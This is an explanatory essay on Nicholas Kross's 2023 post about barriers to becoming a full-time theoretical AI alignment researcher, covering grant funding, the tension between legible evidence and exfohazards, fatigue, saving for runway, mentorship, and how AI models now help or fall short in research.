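# Nicholas Kross on why they were not yet a full-time alignment researcher

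## The post, its author and the field in 2023

*Why I'm Not (Yet) A Full-Time Technical Alignment Researcher* is a short essay by Nicholas Kross, a software engineer who in 2023 studied AI alignment in their spare time. Kross gives eleven numbered reasons why they were not doing alignment research for a living, then lists their qualifications and asks for advice. They wrote the essay for their own blog and also posted it to the discussion sites LessWrong and the EA Forum. Kross dated the list of qualifications 24 May. The EA Forum copy is timestamped 1:26 UTC on 25 May 2023, when it was still the evening of 24 May in New York.

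Few people reacted to the essay, which received 11 points from readers' votes and one comment on the EA Forum. But Kross wrote it from outside the field, before knowing whether they would get in, and it gives a view of the difficulty of entry that funders and training programmes are badly placed to offer.

### Alignment research and where people discuss it

Technical alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It is distinct from AI policy and public advocacy about AI. Some researchers run experiments on existing models. Others work mainly with mathematics and argument, before or without experiments, and people in the field call this theoretical or conceptual alignment.

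Kross wanted to do theoretical work. A companion post from the same weeks, *My AI Alignment Research Agenda and Threat Model Right Now*, split the alignment problem in two: how to steer an AI system's thinking and goals at all, and what goals to give a very capable system once researchers can steer it. Kross hoped to make progress on both through the ideas of John Wentworth, an independent researcher who studies abstraction (roughly, how a mind compresses the world into concepts). A good enough theory of abstraction might let researchers trace a single "thought" through a neural network, or specify human values in a form that a machine could fill in by observation. Kross's "timelines", the field's term for estimates of when such events will happen, were fairly short. Kross wrote that a takeover by a superhuman AI could begin within as little as a year and a half and would probably happen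 within ten years.

Much of the discussion of this research took place on web forums. LessWrong is a site about reasoning and AI where professionals and amateurs post essays, and readers vote and comment on them. The EA Forum works the same way for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good. Many of them count AI among the most urgent problems. Newcomers could also use the forums to show their work to funders, who could read an applicant's posts even if they had no other information about them.

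The field was small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from the same period, cites an estimate of about 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers.

### Kross's qualifications

Kross had a bachelor's degree in computer science with a minor in mathematics from RIT, a university in upstate New York, and a full-time remote programming job. They had some commercial experience building and testing software, and limited experience with TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two standard toolkits for machine learning. They wrote that they had once built a tiny neural network but would struggle to do it again from memory.

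The entries closer to alignment are less substantial, and Kross was frank about that. They had attended the meetings of a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals but skipped the project and neglected much of the reading, partly because they were busy that summer with research and writing for Nonlinear, an organisation that also turns forum posts into audio. They had contributed a small piece of code to a tool for testing language models maintained by EleutherAI, an open-source research group, but suspected that another programmer later had to rewrite their code. They were also drafting entries for an essay contest on AI run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

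The most substantial item was the online part of Wentworth's "stream" in SERI MATS, which Kross was about to start. SERI MATS, now called MATS, is a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with established mentors. A reply from less than a year earlier, evidently written by Kross, mentions working through some of AGI Safety Fundamentals and never having heard of MATS. It appears in the comments under *A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment As A Field*, which Kross posted in June 2022.

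That list was one of several pieces about the field that Kross published before the May 2023 essay. *Quick Thoughts on A.I. Governance* appeared on 30 April 2022, and the *Quick List* followed on 21 June. The list included an early version of the later essay's argument, complaining that newcomers must study for a long time unpaid before anyone will fund them. On 16 March 2023 Kross asked in another title whether effective altruism gets the "best" people, and on 27 March they posted a recorded talk on AI safety at RIT. In *No, You Need to Write Clearer*, published on 29 April 2023, Kross told alignment researchers to spell out every assumption, because so few of them share any. It received 71 points on the EA Forum, far more than the essay published four weeks later. By then Kross had been commenting on the field for over a year, mostly on how it works as a community and much less on its technical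 problems.

### How to earn a living from alignment research in 2023

Someone without private means had roughly three ways to do the work full-time: a job at a laboratory or institute, a grant to an individual, or a paid place in a training programme, which lasted only months. (A doctorate also pays a stipend, but a good machine learning department expected published papers from its applicants, and Kross listed none.)

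Charlie Rogers-Smith's guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) distinguishes research leads, who choose and run projects, from research contributors, who carry out projects that others propose. For experimental work, both kinds of job existed at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit. Contributors did not need a doctorate. DeepMind's rough test for its research engineers was whether a candidate could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Anthropic would consider strong programmers with no machine learning background: "ML is the easy bit, we can teach that." *AI safety technical research*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly tells strong software engineers that they could apply for such jobs right away.

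Theoretical work offered far fewer openings. As of May 2022, Rogers-Smith knew of only one employer with contributor jobs in theory, the Alignment Research Center. Everyone else in theory had to be a lead, who needed their own research direction and very good judgement because theorists get little feedback from experiments. Leads mostly had doctorates, though Rogers-Smith could name ten people without one whose work as leads seemed clearly worth funding.

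The shortage was partly due to the state of the field. In *No, You Need to Write Clearer*, Kross called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its members do not yet agree on basic assumptions. A commenter on *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* argues that nobody knows which skills the work needs, so there is no standard degree for it and no skill that an employer could immediately recognise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest alignment nonprofit, which does mostly theory, had tried internships and workshops but had produced few new theorists.

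Kross's interests therefore did not match their work history. A programmer with commercial experience, at least a strong one, was a plausible candidate for an engineering job on an experimental team. In the May 2023 essay, Kross asks whether their background is enough for "theoretical/mathematical/conceptual work" and does not mention having applied for any job. They may also have had doubts about the employers. A table in *My AI Alignment Research Agenda and Threat Model Right Now* rates OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic "worrying" for their likelihood of causing a catastrophe, including by accident. Those were three of the four employers that Rogers-Smith named for experimental work.

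With a grant, a person could work on alignment without an employer. A common source was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which distributes donations to individuals and small projects. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants from January 2022 through April 2023, worth about $12.2 million. Some went to people who were just starting out. One anonymous applicant received $3,000 to study and gain a background in technical AI. Another grantee received $70,000 for six months to write an overview of alignment research and begin contributing to it. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications and took a median of 29 days to reply.

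Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) were getting harder to obtain when Kross wrote about the difficulty of getting funded, in May 2023. Less money was available for the kind of project the fund supported, and at the end of 2022 its managers raised their standard. They estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. Applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. For the eleven months that began on 1 May 2023, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, report 141 grants and an acceptance rate of 19.3%, about half the earlier rate. The LTFF also funded biosecurity research, a forecasting website and a novel, so neither rate gives the odds for a beginner in alignment.

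Training programmes were a step between studying alignment and working in it. Bergal and colleagues recall that when MATS started, junior researchers had very few chances to try alignment research, and many found a mentor by cold email or at a conference. *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort* (2023), the organisers' announcement, describes four weeks of online training followed by two months of research in Berkeley, California. Earlier participants had received $6,000 for the online part and $16,000 for the months in Berkeley. The online training took 10 hours a week for the first two weeks and 40 hours a week for the last two. Someone with a full-time job could hardly manage those last two weeks unless the organisers agreed to a lighter load, which they said they might.

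According to the programme's own review by Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), 461 people applied that summer and 69 got into the online phase, which ran from 5 to 30 June. Kross was presumably one of the 69. Each mentor set their own entry tasks, and acceptance rates ranged from zero to 31%. Sixty people continued to the research phase, and 37% of them had no more than a bachelor's degree, so Kross's formal education was not unusual there. Whatever the essay suggests about Kross's standing, a selective programme had already judged them worth training, although it had promised them only a month, with a stipend that could not replace a salary.

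### The eleven points

Kross's first seven points form one argument about money and proof of ability. They have rent and food to pay for, so they need an income (1). Grants and jobs go to people who can show in advance that they know what they are doing, with evidence that is "legible", or easy for an outsider to check (2). The recommended way to produce such evidence is to publish ideas, but an idea about alignment may also help someone build more powerful AI, which people in the field call advancing capabilities (3). Kross then considers demonstrating skill instead (4), but replies that many of the relevant skills are slow or risky to demonstrate (5), that nobody measures what Kross is best at (6), and that the skills they can document are not "world-class" (7).

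The next three points concern time and energy. Kross sleeps irregularly and is tired after work, even though the job is comfortable, and careful thinking and writing are work too (8). Their attention medication disturbs their sleep further if they use it to get through an evening of research (9). Their working memory seems poor, which they blame mostly on bad sleep (10). A later reader labels this part of the essay "burnout", a word Kross does not use. Kross describes tiredness and poor sleep rather than a loss of interest, and says they enjoy thinking.

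In point 11, Kross wants a collaborator who knows more formal mathematics and could help with the proofs and the writing. Kross anticipates the objection that this means having the ideas while somebody else does the work, and partly accepts it ("A little, sure!").

Kross gave some of the eleven points more weight than others. In *My AI Alignment Research Agenda and Threat Model Right Now*, they list funding beside mathematical ability, working memory and mental stamina, but call funding the only real bottleneck because a full-time income would let them solve or soften the rest. The eleven-point essay ends more hopefully than its title suggests. Kross expected to be doing the research full-time within a year or two, and was encouraged by Tamsin Leake, who had quickly gone from making independent games to running an alignment nonprofit on grant money. Kross then asked for readers' recommendations,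 and whether they were too paranoid or too modest, had missed one or two key things, or were "doomed to be unhelpful/annoying" to any project they joined.

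## Proving ability to funders without publishing risky ideas

Kross argued that they needed an income, that funders and employers pay only for legible evidence of ability, that newcomers usually produce this evidence by publishing ideas, and that some good ideas about alignment would also help people build more powerful AI. If all four claims are true, a newcomer will sometimes have an idea that would impress a funder but that they ought to keep private. Kross claimed only that legibility and security conflict "at least some of the time", especially for the sorts of ideas they were likely to have.

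The need for an income is hard to dispute. A person can also save up and live on their savings, but Kross had already spent a lot of spare time trying to do that. The argument is weaker in its later claims about what counts as legible and how dangerous a beginner's ideas are.

### Legible evidence and exfohazards

Kross calls the need for legible evidence nearly a tautology, because funders cannot act on evidence they cannot read. That is right, but only the few people who decide on the grant need to be able to read it, so it does not have to be public.

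An exfohazard is information that could do harm if it spread beyond the people who already know it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, settled on the word in a July 2022 post on LessWrong. The alignment company Conjecture notes in its internal policy on the subject that the older word, "infohazard", had two meanings. It could mean information that hurts the person who hears it, or information that endangers everyone if it spreads. The ending of a novel is an infohazard in the first sense, because a reader halfway through would rather not hear it. A cheap way to build a nuclear weapon is an exfohazard, because society would be safer if nobody knew it, even though someone who learned it might profit.

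Something is legible if an outsider can judge it, and an "exfohazard" if an outsider should not see it. A university degree is legible and harmless. A vague hunch about how minds form concepts is illegible and may or may not be dangerous. The conflict is greatest for something like a new training method published with a benchmark result, because funders can see that the method works, but so can anyone who wants to build a more powerful model.

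### Why Kross expected their ideas to be dual-use

Kross thought that anything good they produced might be dual-use (helpful for both alignment and capabilities) because they were following John Wentworth's work on abstraction. Wentworth starts from the fact that most details of a system make no difference far away from it. For example, a person can predict how a balloon full of gas will behave from its temperature, pressure and volume, without knowing the position of each molecule. Wentworth hypothesizes that the world is full of such compact summaries, and that very different minds, including neural networks, will use roughly the same ones. If so, researchers could expect to find human concepts inside an AI system.

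Kross does not explain in the eleven-point essay how this could speed up capabilities. Presumably, a theory of which summaries a mind needs would also describe what a learning system should learn, and engineers could use it to train systems with less data or computing power. Kross gives no example of anyone doing this.

They only hinted at reasons that they might or might not write about "in the near future". Four days later, on 28 May 2023, they published *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous*. Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Kross calls interpretability work dangerous when it makes an AI system more capable without making it more aligned. By their rules of thumb, a project is dangerous if it shows a system's thought patterns more clearly but gives no reliable way to change them, or if it makes powerful models cheaper to train. A project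 is less dangerous if it helps people steer a system, or makes the system safer but somewhat less capable.

Kross then imagines a sealed laboratory that studies only interpretability. If its researchers share their results with a few leading AI companies, the companies will use them to make their models more capable. If they publish, everyone else can do the same. If they keep the results to themselves, no other developer can use them for alignment.

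The essay supports secrecy less strongly than its title suggests. Kross compares the real world with what they would expect to see if interpretability were not dangerous, and concludes that people mostly ignore the work or find little use for it. Kross calls this "a far cry from it being fully-dangerous, at least at present". They also make an exception for one of Wentworth's proposals, which is to find the part of a network that searches for ways to reach a goal and then rewrite the goal. If Wentworth's hypothesis about abstraction holds, Kross thinks this would be "quite safe and alignment-oriented". By their own analysis, the research they most wanted to do would be among the safer kinds once finished. The intermediate steps might be riskier, because a tool that finds the search process before anyone can redirect it would give people a clearer picture of the network without control over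 it, which is the danger Kross warns about.

### How likely a newcomer's idea is to do harm

Another newcomer had the same worry in 2023 and later took part of it back. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* borrows a model that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, made for the field as a whole. The model has three quantities:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers.
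- B is how much they speed up capabilities by accident, as a share of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly.
- C is the harm from speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the good from speeding up safety research by a month.

The accidental harm then cancels a fraction of the benefit equal to A × B × C. Christiano guessed 1% or 10% for A, 10% for B and 10 for C, so the loss would be 1% or 10% of the benefit. If those guesses are right, the field should carry on without much worry.

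An average over the field doesn't show whether a particular idea is safe to publish, and the newcomer admitted that nobody could supply real numbers for a single idea. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that people new to the field "wildly overthink the harms of publishing", and that the anxiety drives some of them away. Another commenter agreed about beginners, but believed that alignment research might already have done great harm by speeding up capabilities, and worried about people who had been in the field for years and made some progress. The newcomer then added a note at the top of the post, saying that they had been too new to judge what was hazardous and that their determination never to advance capabilities even slightly had held back their own progress.

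Kross later argued for sharing less. About a year after the eleven-point essay, Tamsin Leake urged alignment researchers to stop publishing ideas about AI and to discuss them only with trusted colleagues. Kross added in the comments that researchers should not share even failed ideas, because reporting a failure saves other people the time they would have spent on it. To anyone who hoped to turn insights about AI into money or a career, Kross answered that a person that clever could get those things "pretty efficiently" in other ways. This is compatible with the 2023 essay, in which Kross wanted a salary for alignment work in particular, but it is hard to reconcile with the essay's tone, since Kross is presented there as having abilities that nobody measures and being unable to turn them into a salary. Another commenter asked how people were supposed to establish themselves as researchers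 if they published nothing.

A longer reply to Leake addressed Kross's premise directly. It argued that ideas that help capabilities a lot are hard to find, and that anyone who has one will struggle to convince others without a record of being right. On this view, researchers ignore most untested ideas because there are too many of them and no easy way to know which are correct. If this is true, the obscurity that keeps a newcomer from getting a grant also makes their ideas less dangerous. An engineer at OpenAI is unlikely to spend computing time on a stranger's blog post about abstraction. Kross did not go as far as agreeing, but treated the matter as open, answering that these were empirical claims people could put odds on.

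There is also an argument on Kross's side. One researcher, looking back on a private project, said the team had worried that inexperience might leave them with little chance of a big success, while sharing their ideas would still carry a fixed 15% chance of greatly helping capabilities. On those numbers, secrecy could easily be the better choice. But it is odd to assume that inexperience lowers the chance of success and leaves the 15% unchanged, and the same researcher said that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such matters. Kross was right that the risk is not zero, but for a first piece of theoretical writing without experiments, it is probably much smaller than the disadvantage of staying unknown.

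### Getting funded without publishing everything

Wentworth did the kind of research that Kross considered risky, and published most of it. He wrote in his guide *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) that he expected to make about $90,000 that year as an independent researcher, and that each grant application took about a day to write. He had left a data science job in late 2018 and received his first grant in late 2019. He guessed that someone with a similar background who knew from the start what they wanted might need only a few months, though that background included undergraduate courses that looked "an awful lot like a PhD program".

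The guide also summarises how Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, thought about applicants. To get a grant for alignment research, a person usually needed one of three things: an application that clearly showed an understanding of the problem and a real strategy, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or online writing that showed the same understanding. Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on online writing, so Kross had the standard advice right. A strong application or a reference doesn't require publishing anything, but both are harder to get. Wentworth says that convincing applications are rare and that it takes a long time to meet people who might give a reference, especially for those outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

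Even the online writing doesn't have to give away a technique. Wentworth advises applicants to say which problems in alignment matter most and how they would solve them, and guesses that a large majority of people who can explain this clearly get paid. A good post can explain why a problem is central and why earlier attempts failed, and leave the most sensitive part of the proposed solution for the application. Kross was already writing this way. *No, You Need to Write Clearer* and the essay on interpretability both showed some of Kross's reasoning, and neither contained a method that anyone could use to train a better model. Applicants also don't have to publish every idea they have, because funders can judge them by a few good ones.

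Leake seems to have done roughly this. In *publishing alignment research and exfohazards*, Leake describes using blog posts to think more clearly and get feedback, but increasingly having ideas for posts that might also help capabilities. No site let an author choose who could read each post, so Leake sent unlisted drafts to a very small number of trusted people. Leake later co-founded Orthogonal, a nonprofit working on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it means for something to have and pursue goals), and led its research. Leake's quick success had encouraged Kross, but it is also a counterexample to the strong form of Kross's argument, because Leake shared the fear of exfohazards, held some ideas back and still found funding. However, Kross had heard of Leake because Leake succeeded, and it is unknown how many others tried the same and failed.

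Private review is of limited help to newcomers. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* recommends deciding case by case, and at first limiting who sees work that could greatly advance capabilities. That suits people who already have trusted colleagues, but a newcomer has to become known before anyone will read their private drafts, which is the problem they started with. Wentworth's partial remedy is to write to experienced researchers and ask for feedback, since they ignore most posts but are much more likely to respond to a direct request. Nanda warned, however, that having to consult a senior researcher before each post makes people anxious and leads them to write less.

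A trial under a mentor avoids most of these difficulties, and Kross was about to begin one in Wentworth's stream of SERI MATS. Few people were better able than Wentworth to judge whether an idea about abstraction was dangerous. Wentworth had also received several grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and knew some of its decision-makers, so a recommendation from Wentworth would be the kind of reference Habryka had in mind. Kross lists the programme among their qualifications but does not mention this advantage.

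Funders have good reasons not to pay for invisible work indefinitely. If a researcher reports important progress but cannot show it, funders cannot tell whether the researcher is right, mistaken or lying. MIRI kept much of its research private from 2018, but Yudkowsky had already published enough for donors to form a view of his thinking. Secrecy can also damage the research itself. According to a 2021 account, Leverage Research stopped seeing publication as a way to get good feedback after its theory of psychology had a disappointing reception. It could then no longer tell whether its discoveries were new or valuable, and it put great effort into work that was hard for outsiders to understand and not very useful.

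Some people in effective altruism reply that demands for frequent, checkable results slow down the best researchers in a field without settled methods. That may be true, but it's a reason to give a few years of freedom to people who have already proven their ability, and Kross was asking how to prove theirs. For a beginner, a grant of several months followed by a private review of the results seems a fair compromise.

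### Demonstrating skill instead of ideas

Funders did not expect every newcomer to have published papers, so Kross also considers proving their skill directly, but finds a fault in each method. A new machine learning algorithm might speed up capabilities. Public notes on extensive technical reading would be evidence of diligence but only weak evidence of research talent. Another technical project would take time away from original research, and that lost time matters a great deal if powerful AI is close.

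The complaint about algorithms applies only to algorithms that improve on existing ones. Reproducing a published paper reveals nothing new, and DeepMind itself used this as a rough test for research engineers. At ten hours a week, a 300-hour reproduction would take about seven months of evenings and weekends. That is a long time if an AI takeover could begin within a year and a half, as Kross thought, but such a short timeline is an equal objection to the year or two that Kross expected to need before going full-time. A more serious drawback is that a reproduction mainly proves engineering skill, and Kross wanted to do theory.

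Reading notes can show more ability than Kross allows if they include the reader's own disagreements. Wentworth calls it "a very promising sign" when someone reads existing work and notices a flaw in its strategy that a typical LessWrong reader would miss. Notes that explain such a flaw are evidence of judgement, and they rarely help anyone build a more powerful model.

Kross's complaints about measurement are partly right. Kross believed their best abilities included fast learning, very general knowledge, clear thinking, generating ideas and "security mindset" (the habit of looking for ways a plan could fail). No test covers these, and Kross wished for something like Human Benchmark, a website of quick tests of reaction time and memory, for the kinds of thinking that alignment research needs. General knowledge becomes visible when someone applies it. For example, Wentworth credits systems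 biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory with many insights into agency. Fast learning and clear thinking are harder to show, and Kross claims to have them only with enough sleep and energy. A funder who had only Kross's word for these abilities could not give them much weight.

Kross did not think the abilities they could document were "world-class." They mentioned their degree, their programming experience, and a score above 700 out of 800 on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They were comparing themselves with the people MIRI and OpenAI seemed to hire. That comparison matters for a job at either organization, but the Long-Term Future Fund was also paying people to study, and SERI MATS had just accepted Kross.

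MATS has become much more competitive since then. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, which accepts about 4% of applicants. In summer 2023, 15% of applicants reached the online phase. Simon Lermen, who has taken part in MATS twice, writes in *Simon Lermen's Shortform* that participants have become much better, as measured by mentors' feedback, the acceptance rate and scores on CodeSignal, a standardised programming test.

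A programming test would have spared Kross the dilemma about publishing, since candidates can take one without revealing their ideas. But it would have measured almost none of what they thought they were good at. Habryka has complained that about half the participants could not really explain, at the end of the programme, why AI might threaten human survival. Lermen thinks this is "sadly somewhat true" and recalls people in the later of the two cohorts who seemed never to have thought about it. Kross had been thinking and writing about the question for more than a year, which a coding score would not have shown.

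## Time, energy, savings and the wish for a collaborator

Kross could have safely shared a programming test, a reproduced paper or critical reading notes. But Kross would have had to produce these after work, when poor sleep and a full day of programming left them too tired to think and write carefully.

Kross wrote less about this tiredness than about the argument over publishing, but the tiredness probably mattered more, because a full-time job takes up most of every working day and a newcomer rarely has an idea that is too risky to publish.

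### Slack and signals

Kross had described the problem more precisely in an earlier note, which they pinned to the top of their short posts on LessWrong. Kross needed "slack" (time, energy and money left over after work and bills) to produce signals of ability, such as a good post or a finished project. But funders and employers wanted to see those signals before paying for any slack.

This circle would remain even if every idea about alignment were safe to publish, because Kross would still have to work out their ideas and write them up in the evenings. Kross points out that the same circle kept them from a better programming job. The signals for that job would be coding projects at home, night classes and certificates, none of which could help anyone build a dangerous AI system.

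Kross still had some energy to spare. They had entered three AI-related contests with cash prizes and won money in two, though they did poorly in the one most useful for alignment. In the spring of 2023 they also published several essays and got into SERI MATS while working full-time. They were making progress, but slowly for someone who expected powerful AI soon.

A funder could break the circle by paying before the signals exist. Kross thought of asking for about $30,000 to build a website with everything known about technical alignment. They wanted all the money upfront, without doing an unpaid demonstration first, and wondered who "in their right mind" would agree to that. The doubt was reasonable, since a funder who pays on those terms has almost no way to choose between applicants. A small grant is easier to justify because the funder can look at the results before paying more. The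 Long-Term Future Fund once gave a beginner $3,000 for study, which would cover about a month of modest living costs.

### Buying time with savings

Kross also considered building up "runway", meaning enough savings to live on for a while without a job. Kross wrote that their wages let them save only at a "glacially slow pace", but gave no figures, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that a year without income costs $30,000, the size of the grant Kross had in mind, and that a person can save $500 a month. The time needed is the cost of the year divided by the monthly saving:

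$30,000 ÷ $500 per month = 60 months, or five years

At $1,000 a month it would take two and a half years, and at $250 a month it would take ten.

Kross wrote that they did not want to "suck it up for 5 years and save money". Their timelines were mostly shorter than 15 years, so five years of saving would use up more than a third of the time they thought was left. They were 23 and worried that the energy and flexibility needed for mathematical work might fade after 25, which would make starting at 28 unattractive. They gave no evidence for that belief.

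Living more cheaply raises the monthly saving and lowers the cost of the year off. If the person in the example kept the job but cut their spending from $2,500 to $2,000 a month, they would save $1,000 a month and the year off would cost $24,000, so they could save enough in two years instead of five. Kross was looking for a similar saving through cheap land outside New York State with a shed that was legal to live in, had decent internet access and was less than 30 minutes from a grocery shop. They were not sure how to find such a place at a price they could save up within a year.

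Kross did not discuss part-time work in the essay or the pinned note. The person in the example takes home $3,000 a month, so giving up one working day in five would cost about $600 a month, slightly more than they were saving. Over five years, one free day a week adds up to about 250 days, or roughly a working year. The savings would have paid for as much time, but the free days start in the first week, so the person would have work to show a funder long before the five years were over. However, the employer has to agree, and the person saves nothing for emergencies.

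Kross also recognised that living off savings would help only if they turned out to be good enough for paid alignment work, or for some other job that did not start early in the morning.

### Two people who tried

Richard Möhn (2020), in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, describes running out of funding before reaching that point. Like Kross, he had a bachelor's degree in computer science. He began as a research student in Kagoshima, Japan, in April 2016 and took a part-time job a year later to support himself while he wrote software that he hoped would persuade research organisations to hire him. Ought, an AI research nonprofit, did not hire him, but he improved one of its programs anyway. Paul Christiano then funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund and one other fund rejected his applications for more money, and he gave up in March 2020.

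Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month because a freelancer has to pay for social insurance and put money aside for periods without work. That is $60,000 a year, which would take ten years to save at $500 a month.

Möhn had nine months of the paid time that Kross wanted, but it was not enough. He writes that his results were not good enough to convince Christiano to continue, and that he had not built relationships with people who could have convinced the two funds of his potential. He knew too little mathematics and machine learning, and spent months of the funded time on self-study. Two weeks after publishing his account, he added that his biggest mistake had probably been to pursue results and jobs from the start. He thought he would have produced results much faster once funded if he had studied the basics from 2016 to 2018. Later that year he decided that projects might have been fine if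 he had kept to one area instead of starting from scratch each time.

Möhn's experience is some evidence against Kross's view that a full-time income would let them solve or ease their other problems. Funding gave Möhn time, but he still had to learn the mathematics and find people who would vouch for him, and nine months was too short for both. This is only one case, and Möhn blames his own choices rather than the funders.

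A commenter on Wentworth's guide to independent research took much less risk. They kept a normal industry job, did research as a hobby, and left only once they had a new source of income. They warned that some jobs leave people without the time or energy for side projects. Kross's job seems to have been like that, even though it was comfortable. Kross also had to join a voice call every morning and be online at the same time as colleagues, so they could not do research while fresh and leave the programming for later.

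### A partner who knows the mathematics

Kross partly accepted the objection that wanting a mathematical collaborator means wanting to have the ideas while someone else does the work. Kross also did not know whether anyone would hire or fund them on that basis.

The objection is stronger than Kross acknowledged. In theoretical alignment, researchers find out whether an idea is good largely by doing the mathematics. To test a plausible claim such as "different minds form similar concepts", someone has to define a mind and a concept, and say how similar two concepts must be. Many versions of the claim may turn out to be false or trivial. A partner who does this work is deciding what the idea is, and could fairly ask what Kross adds. Kross would have to show that their starting points were better than those the partner could find alone, which brings back the problem of proving an ability that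 nobody measures.

Kross still meant to learn some of the mathematics themselves. In another short note, they list posts they might write while working with Orthogonal, Leake's nonprofit, and decide to finish learning the basics of Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect before writing most of them. Kross may have wanted someone to think with more than someone to hand work to.

A researcher who has been learning from Wentworth full-time since 1 January 2026 describes such a relationship. They had a deep background in computer science and software engineering and had managed communications at MIRI, but did not know several other subjects the work needs, so they have spent more of the year studying than thinking new thoughts. A few hours of explanation from Wentworth give them about a week of material to work through.

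Close mentoring of this kind takes much more of the learner's time than the mentor's. If absorbing one such conversation takes a 40-hour week, someone with ten free hours a week would need a month. Even with the right partner, Kross would have needed more slack to benefit fully. Full-time study also does not guarantee an income, and Kross was still waiting to hear about a grant application.

Wentworth and this researcher also divide the work the opposite way from what Kross imagined. The newcomer plans to write up the many ideas that Wentworth has never properly written down. They expect this to sometimes expose a missing or slightly wrong piece and lead to a new insight. A newcomer who hands the writing to someone else loses that chance. Kross had already written about how to explain alignment research clearly, and might have done better to offer to write up Wentworth's ideas than to offer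 their own.

### What AI can now do for a researcher without a partner

AI can now do much of the mathematics that Kross wanted help with. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a paper in which an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, a well-behaved rule for moving points) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles, must map some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one containing only zero. Claude constructed an operator that does not. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three independent proof checkers accepted the formal version.

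People also work with models as partners. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had solved another famous problem with Claude's help. A newcomer may not have access to Anthropic's internal models, but turning a first idea about abstraction into definitions and lemmas is also far easier than solving a famous problem.

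A proof checker shows that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions capture what a person meant. Go Check Yourself therefore also confirmed that the formal statement concerned Hilbert spaces and not merely Banach spaces, a broader class for which mathematicians already had counterexamples. This was possible because everyone agreed on what the problem was. Alignment researchers have no agreed statement of what it would mean for an AI system's concepts to match a person's, so someone in Kross's position would still have to judge whether a model's theorem was about what they cared about.

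Models are also much weaker at judging which safety research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, using only scores the researchers had given with strong confidence. They estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

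With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. The proposals were for experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence about theory. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares more than 90,000 research proposals by six models, based on the literature up to 2025, with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from models, found the models' proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success.

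Kross's wish to have the ideas while somebody else does the work is therefore more realistic than it was in 2023. A model can do much of the mathematics and writing, and the person can choose the problem, which models still do poorly. But choosing the problem and checking that the model's definitions mean what the person intended both require careful thinking, and Kross had too little energy for that after work. Competent mathematics in a grant application is also weaker evidence of the applicant's ability now that a model could have written it.

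## How the field takes in newcomers: Kross's proposals and the replies

Kross attributed these difficulties partly to the field. In their pinned note on LessWrong, they wrote that the field's incentive is "to never discourage me from the work", but also to withhold grants, jobs and continuing support until Kross had signalled their abilities.

Funders and established researchers can encourage a newcomer to try, judge whether they are good enough, train them, or fund them while they learn. Kross had plenty of encouragement and some training, but lacked funding and a clear judgement of their ability. They had talked to many people at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in 2022 and had video coaching from AI Safety Support, an organisation that advised newcomers, but still did not know whether they were "cut out" for the work. AI Safety Support reportedly turned nobody away, so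 getting a session wasn't evidence of talent. An honest rejection with reasons might have helped Kross more than further encouragement, because they were deciding whether to spend years saving and studying.

### Paid training for people without evidence

Kross had already proposed a remedy in June 2022, in *A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment As A Field*. They asked how anyone becomes good enough for MIRI, or whichever group has the best approach, before working there. The organisations were small and selective, and independent researchers could win grants only after long unpaid study. Kross admitted to taking "weird career/financial risks" in the hope of becoming secure enough to work on alignment full-time. More cautious people might save for years in a normal job, or decide out of modesty that they were not good enough. Kross thought this was a bad way to choose people, because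 alignment needs cautious researchers.

That last step is doubtful, because someone can be reckless with their savings and still check every assumption in a proof. The financial risk is also much smaller for people with rich parents, so a field that relies on it to filter newcomers is partly selecting for family money.

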